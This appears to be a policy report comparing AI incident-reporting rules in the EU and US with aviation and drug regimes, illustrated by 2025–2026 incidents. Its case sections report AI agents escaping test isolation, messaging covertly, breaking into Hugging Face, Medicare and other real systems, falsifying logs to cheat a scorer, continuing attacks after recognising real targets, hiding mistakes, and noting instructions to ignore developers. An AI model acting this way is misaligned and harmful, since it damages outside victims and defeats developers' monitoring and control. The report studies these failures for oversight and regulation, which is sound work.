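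Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They started with OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They multiplied this by the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot, and then by the share of undesired answers in OpenAI's tests. That share fell from about 60% to 8% during 2025 as OpenAI introduced new models.

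| United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with undesired answers | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with undesired answers | 60% | 33% |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |

Cases tripled in both databases, while the estimated share of bad answers fell by almost half. The OECD monitor initially returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold increase, but the researchers then removed duplicates and articles that did not describe a particular case.

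The estimates in millions are probably too high, because OpenAI had tested its models on especially difficult conversations. The decline in the rate of bad answers is also uncertain. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their figures, they estimated a 59% probability that use grew while the rate fell, and a 10% probability that the rate rose. In the remaining 32% of simulations, the trend was too small to classify. They could not draw even a tentative conclusion about cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not report failed attempts.

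Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 AIID incidents in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* and found that outsiders, such as journalists, users and researchers, had detected 95% of them. They found no evidence of the monitoring that European law requires in 77% of the incidents, but the requirement was not yet in force for almost the whole period studied. Incidents that companies detected themselves were about 17 times as likely to show such evidence, but this comparison is partly circular because the researchers counted the way an incident was detected as evidence of monitoring. Faults that companies find and fix quietly seldom appear in the news, so the true share detected by outsiders must be lower than 95%.

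The incidents in companies' internal records, by contrast, can come mostly from automated monitors. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38% of incidents and monitors caught the rest. These records, too, omit failures that nobody noticed.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to look for failures as well as report them. Its main surveillance duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software used in hiring, lending and policing, and safety components of products such as machinery. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to write a plan for monitoring it after release and to collect and analyse data on its performance. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act does not specify how to analyse the data.

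Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happen. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

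Near misses do not have to be reported. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the provider must report before the deadline if it establishes a probable causal link earlier, and may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hinder a later investigation, but it does not have to wait for their permission. The authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures.

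For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because manufacturers already have to report injuries under the device rules.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Under the amended Article 113, the first three sections of Chapter III apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so they formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 therefore probably do not oblige anyone to monitor or report anything until December 2027.

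Providers also lack final guidance on Article 73, which the Act required the European Commission to issue by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. The wording matters because "a breach of fundamental rights" could mean one unfair rejection by hiring software or thousands. The draft would make only large-scale breaches reportable, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025).

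### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 covers a small group of general-purpose models that the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", mainly because developers used exceptional amounts of computing power to train them. Since August 2025, their providers have had to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", a duty the 2026 amendment did not postpone. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets the exact deadlines. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists them.

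| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Largest models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread breach of laws protecting individuals | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

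Under the Code, the company updates its report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The company must explain the cause and include any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. A near miss alone does not trigger a report, but the AI Office may learn of earlier warnings after a serious incident. A company may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest, which suits software that runs in many identical copies.

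The Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts disagree about whether this exemption covers a model that escapes from a test and affects outside systems.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies only to developers of the most capable models. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

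1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

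The developer has 15 days to report an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority able to respond.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set a 72-hour reporting deadline and apply from 2027. LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. An earlier version of the New York law required reports only for much greater harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.

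The fourth kind is the only one that resembles a near miss, and it addresses the fear that a capable system might hide its intentions. But the developer has to notice that the model has deceived it and judge that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer that explains the behaviour away, as Boeing did with the broken MD-11 bearings, may never file a report.

These state laws would miss many ordinary failures. If a chatbot encouraged one person to commit suicide, the developer would probably not have to tell California, because nobody had stolen the model or lost control of it and the harm was not a catastrophe. In Europe, the provider of one of the largest models would have to report the death within ten days if it had reason to suspect that the chatbot contributed. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer would have to report the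 theft under the European Code but not under the state laws.

### How the AI laws compare with older rules

The table compares the main duties under American rules for drugs, devices and aircraft with those under the AI laws.

| | Drugs | Medical devices | Aviation | EU AI Act | US state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals | Airlines, manufacturers | Providers of high-risk systems and the largest models | Developers of the most capable models |
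| Threshold | Suspected reaction | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | Accident or serious defect | Serious harm or breach of fundamental rights | Four kinds of critical safety incident |
| Near misses | Not required | Dangerous malfunctions | Voluntary reports to NASA | Only as background to a serious incident, for the largest models | Only dangerous deception |
| Deadline | 15 days if serious and unexpected | Usually 30 days | Immediately for accidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days or 24 hours in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
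| Independent investigator | None | None | NTSB | None | None |
| Power to order a correction | FDA can require warnings or withdraw approval | FDA can order a recall, but rarely does | FAA can issue airworthiness directives | Authorities can order a correction or withdrawal | None in California |
| Protection for reporters | Confidentiality | A report is not an admission of fault | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Whistleblower protection | Whistleblower protection in California |

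Reporting deadlines for AI are as short as those for drugs and shorter than those for devices. But reporting a few days sooner makes little difference if a company takes years to recognise the fault, as Philips did with its breathing machines.

A law that requires a report only after serious harm leaves out near misses, which provide most of the useful warnings. The AI laws also lack an independent investigator like the NTSB, although European authorities can order corrections, as the FAA can.

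### The case for copying older systems

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked academics for advice on regulating AI in September 2024, after vetoing a safety bill. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a reporting system based partly on those for vaccines, vehicles, aircraft and cyberattacks. They argue mainly that regulators do not have to predict every danger. If the rules define a reportable event by its result, such as an injury or financial loss, a report can reveal a cause that nobody had thought of. Britain's Yellow Card scheme works the same way.

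Bommasani and colleagues also expect companies to correct faults sooner when reports reveal a weakness that several products share. They recommend requiring developers to report harms and letting users report them voluntarily. The list of harms covered would start narrow, and regulators would revise it as they learned more. Regulators would pass each report to the existing agency that deals with that kind of harm, so a report about a medical chatbot could go to a health regulator.

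Mengesha and colleagues, citing Wei and Heim, credit systematic monitoring with making aviation, nuclear power and medicine safer. The history of aviation supports this, though better designs and compulsory repairs also made flying safer.

One proposal in the California report would weaken the system. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer could be exempt from compulsory reporting if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary of the results. That developer would then not have to report failures its tests had missed.

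### Cost, legal risk and unread reports

The California report presents reporting as relatively cheap because a company has to act only when an event occurs. It also cites an estimate that a US programme requiring reports of cyberattacks will cost billions of dollars over ten years. Both can be true because the cost depends mostly on how many events the law covers. Sidhu and colleagues describe a dispute over how many it should cover. Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, including harms that look trivial alone but are severe in total. Others worry about the burden on companies and on the officials who would have to read the reports.

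A narrow law is cheaper and produces more consistent reports, but it may produce very few. A system like NASA's, which offers limited immunity for voluntary reports, might capture near misses without a legal duty to report every one.

Companies may also fear that a report will become evidence against them in court. The European Commission has tried to reassure them that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal compares this to the EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, under which a company that reports a data breach does not automatically face a penalty. However, it doubts that the principle will hold in practice. Aviation's limited immunity goes further, but it protects individuals, not companies. Giving AI companies similar immunity might bring in more reports, but it might also let them escape responsibility for serious harm.

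Finally, reports are useless if nobody studies them, which was a problem with the FDA's device reports in the 1990s. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, so the Commission will be able to compare cases from all member states with those the AI Office receives about the largest models. Mengesha and colleagues are therefore partly wrong to object that reports under the Act will go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. But the Commission will need enough skilled staff to compare the cases, and outside researchers will not be able to check its conclusions unless it publishes the evidence.

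## What was caught and how late: AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within about five days. In 2026 several AI companies took weeks or months to discover that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' computers. The flattery was less serious, but anyone who used the chatbot could see it.

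### The flattering update

OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The new version of GPT-4o encouraged users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

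Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The detection delay was therefore about three days and the correction delay about two.

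OpenAI could act this fast because the fault showed up immediately in ordinary conversations and because it still had the earlier version, as Airbus did with the A320. Users' ratings were a poor way to detect the problem, since they had helped cause it. Someone who enjoys being told that a rash decision is brave has no reason to complain, and any harm comes later, outside the conversation. OpenAI's account describes how the model behaved but doesn't report what happened to people who took its advice.

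### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI was training research models that it did not intend to release. The agents worked on isolated computers, and many of them were not supposed to use the internet or communicate with one another. They did both, using a shared software store as a message board. The table combines OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which describes the June alert.

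| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the message board and the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff on call decide not to stop the test |
| 4 to 8 July | The agents' activity crashes the software store; OpenAI rebuilds it, and the agents start a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data |
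| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

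Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI later asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI had three warnings before the breach: the observation in late May, the alert in June and the crash in July. Security staff responded to the crash by closing one route and removing exposed credentials. But the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen it more than a month earlier. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests, and the message board was back on the day the rebuilt store opened. As with the DC-10's cargo door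 and the 737 MAX, people had seen the fault before the worst failure but had not understood how dangerous it was.

Stopping the test on 27 June might have prevented the breach two weeks later. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It also found in its training records that unauthorised messages between agents became more frequent during a training run that helped produce the main model involved. OpenAI therefore had evidence of a growing problem before the breach, but improved its monitoring for this behaviour only afterwards.

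Stored records may be less dependable in future. According to METR and Redwood, the agents put great effort into altering the logs of their own actions to convince a scoring program that they had solved the problems honestly. Although the agents weren't trying to fool investigators, the altered logs could also mislead anyone relying on them to detect misconduct.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, but asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The investigators could explain how the agents cooperated, but not why staff had overlooked the warnings in May and June. By contrast, after the MD-11 crash at Louisville, the NTSB traced Boeing's decisions back 23 years.

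### Anthropic's search of old tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check whether its own agents had done anything similar. It searched 141,006 past test runs in which Claude might have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of those runs had led to break-ins at three real organisations.

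The tests were security exercises in which a model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's computers. Anthropic had told the models that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. The internet connection was actually open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran the exercises.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. It recognised each time that the company was real, but carried on.
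- Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public website for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used what it obtained to get into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped by itself once it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the next. It contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The first break-in went undetected for about three months, but the search took two days, so Anthropic could have found it much sooner if it had looked.

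Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic had generally run automatic checks on only a sample of its test records, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A random sample of 1% of these runs would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to check about 55,000 runs, or 39% of them. Sampling works well for estimating how often a common fault occurs, but a company has to search everything to be sure of catching a rare and serious one.

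### One contractor, four companies

Irregular also ran tests for OpenAI, Meta and Google, and their models had broken into real systems too. Google's Gemini did so three times in May, once by guessing passwords and twice by using publicly exposed credentials. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini stopped when it identified the companies it had broken into as real.

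Irregular says it told the companies concerned in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, about four months after they happened and seven weeks after Irregular's notice. *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported them. Google said it had contacted the affected organisations.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that these were mainly failures to manage a supplier, because one badly configured test explains what had looked like four separate escapes. This correction is useful when counting incidents, since four announcements about one fault are weaker evidence of a trend than four independent faults. The badly configured test does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. A month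 later it described both kinds of failure, saying that the models had reasoned their way past evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

The Hugging Face breach also differed because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment, whereas the internet connection had been left open in Irregular's tests.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent obtained non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

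OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of training and test runs. It did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, and then at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. He announced it on 24 September and said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

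| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the public announcement | 14 days |

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The complaint is fair, since the company knew about the breach for at least four weeks before warning the agency that had to repair the portal. But the government was also slow to pass on the warning.

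### The false police tip and the visa applications

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia, and the police had marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

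*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US visa form but submitted the real one 20 times. The State Department processed none of the applications. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that one dated from May and the other 19 from August. The August submissions came after Anthropic had found the July break-ins and begun to tighten its cybersecurity tests, but those corrections did not stop the same kind of mistake in a different task.

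### How the failures came to light

The table lists the incidents in the order in which they began.

| Incident | First occurred | Detected | Made public | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | Within about a week | OpenAI, from early use and feedback |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | April 2026 | 23 to 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic, searching old tests |
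| Gemini's three break-ins | May 2026 | By late July | 18 September | Irregular, which told Google |
| Visa applications | May 2026 | By October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 24 September | OpenAI, searching old runs |
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| False police tip | July 2026 | By October | 9 October | Anthropic |

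In 2026 Hugging Face was the only victim known to have detected an attack before a company told it. Two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, and Services Australia learned of its breach from an email. A system that relied on complaints would have missed most of these cases. Active surveillance worked much better because the companies had kept records of their agents' actions and could search them within days or weeks.

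In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, outsiders had detected almost all the incidents, because its cases come largely from the news.

OpenAI's public announcement of its breach on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July, and Irregular notified the companies concerned around the same time. OpenAI's report probably brought several hidden incidents to light in about ten days.

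Other incidents have probably gone undisclosed. On 16 September OpenAI announced six more, the earliest from the previous October, in which models hid mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, or put files on the public internet. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that one model wrote itself notes that included instructions to ignore its developers. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while". With drugs, researchers can read hospital notes to count what doctors failed to report, but outsiders can't yet do the same for AI because only the companies hold the records of their tests.

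### Failures before release

Apart from the GPT-4o update, most of the incidents in the table occurred in testing or internal use. Post-market surveillance is based on the assumption that a product can do little harm to the public before it goes on sale. When a DC-10's cargo door blew off during certification tests in 1970, no passengers were aboard. But an AI agent can damage an outside company during a test if its internet access has been left on.

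Testing can be more dangerous than ordinary use because developers switch off some safeguards to find out what a model is capable of. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour that led to its July disclosures. OpenAI never planned to sell the model that did most to cause the Hugging Face breach, so a law that applied only to products on the market might not have covered it.

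California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Most of the state's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. LawAI considers it far from clear whether the laws of California, New York or Illinois would cover the breach. The agents tried to deceive an automatic scorer, but it is uncertain whether this counts as the dangerous deception the laws describe.

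OpenAI notified the European authorities. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this breach was reportable under the EU's AI Act but that future ones may not be. The breach involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and the internal research model. If it had involved only the research model, the Act's exemption for pre-release research would have been a stronger defence.

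On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The investigations could settle how far the exemption reaches. Until they do, a company could reasonably say it doesn't know whether it must report a model that escapes from a test.

### The American response

Members of Congress reacted within two days of OpenAI's announcement. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes one bill that would let federal authorities halt AI models and another that would require independent security audits of the most powerful ones. By 9 September Congress had passed no incident-reporting law, and the White House's AI framework had no process for reporting incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Alabama's attorney general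 had meanwhile sent OpenAI a subpoena.

After Anthropic's disclosures in October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair any harm. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

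The task force called reporting a national security obligation, but its statement named no penalty for companies that don't comply. This makes the demand somewhat weak, like the service bulletins that airlines could postpone in 1972. The task force has also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This would resemble the limited immunity that American pilots receive.

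### GovAI's seven proposals

In September, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published seven recommendations for American states and the EU. The right-hand column lists a 2026 event relevant to each.

| Proposal | Relevant event |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet in late May, before they had harmed anyone outside |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The break-ins took place before release or during internal use |
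| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | METR and Redwood examined only one week |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | OpenAI identified itself five days after Hugging Face announced the breach |
| Specify which records developers must keep | Anthropic could search 141,006 runs because it had kept them |
| Test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly | Google confirmed its incidents seven weeks after Irregular's notice |
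| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board on the day the repaired system opened |

A rule covering failures before release would make the most difference, because without it the other rules would not apply to most of these cases. A rule for reporting near misses is harder to design. OpenAI's search covered billions of runs, so requiring a report each time an agent tried something forbidden might produce far too many to read. The FAA already depends on Boeing to sort a far smaller number of reports. Regulators could start with a narrower rule, such as requiring companies to report whenever an agent reaches the internet from a test that was supposed to be closed.

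The ability to trace agents would help victims most. Hugging Face could close the holes in its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. If Hugging Face had been able to identify the agents when it found the attack, it could have warned OpenAI several days before OpenAI worked out its own role.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic now runs a program that monitors its cybersecurity tests as they happen. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the program blocks the action, ends the test and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked its outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is closed, and to tell models not to use the internet, rather than that they have no access to it. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

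OpenAI delayed some training after the Hugging Face breach and introduced stricter isolation and monitoring, but in September another research model still gained limited internet access. The company then paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

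Cutting off an agent's internet access is more dependable than a fast halt, because it limits the damage the agent can do even if nobody notices it misbehaving. But it makes some tests less realistic, and it cannot protect the public from released agents that need the internet to work. A fast halt shortens only the correction delay. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had an alert and decided not to stop the test, so a faster switch would not have helped. Anthropic has had a similar problem in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automatic monitors as false alarms.

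OpenAI also aims to tell the public about straightforward cases within six business days and about those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, may take longer. The Medicare breach would probably have been one of these, although the agency needed the information quickly to repair its portal. A separate deadline for warning victims would get them this information sooner without forcing the company to publish details of a weakness that attackers could still use.

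Both companies have given outsiders more access. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will each assess an agreed part of its work. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask for delays. These assessors could notice a warning that the company's own staff have explained away, if the agreed scope includes the records where it appears. Unlike the NTSB, they depend on the companies' consent for access.
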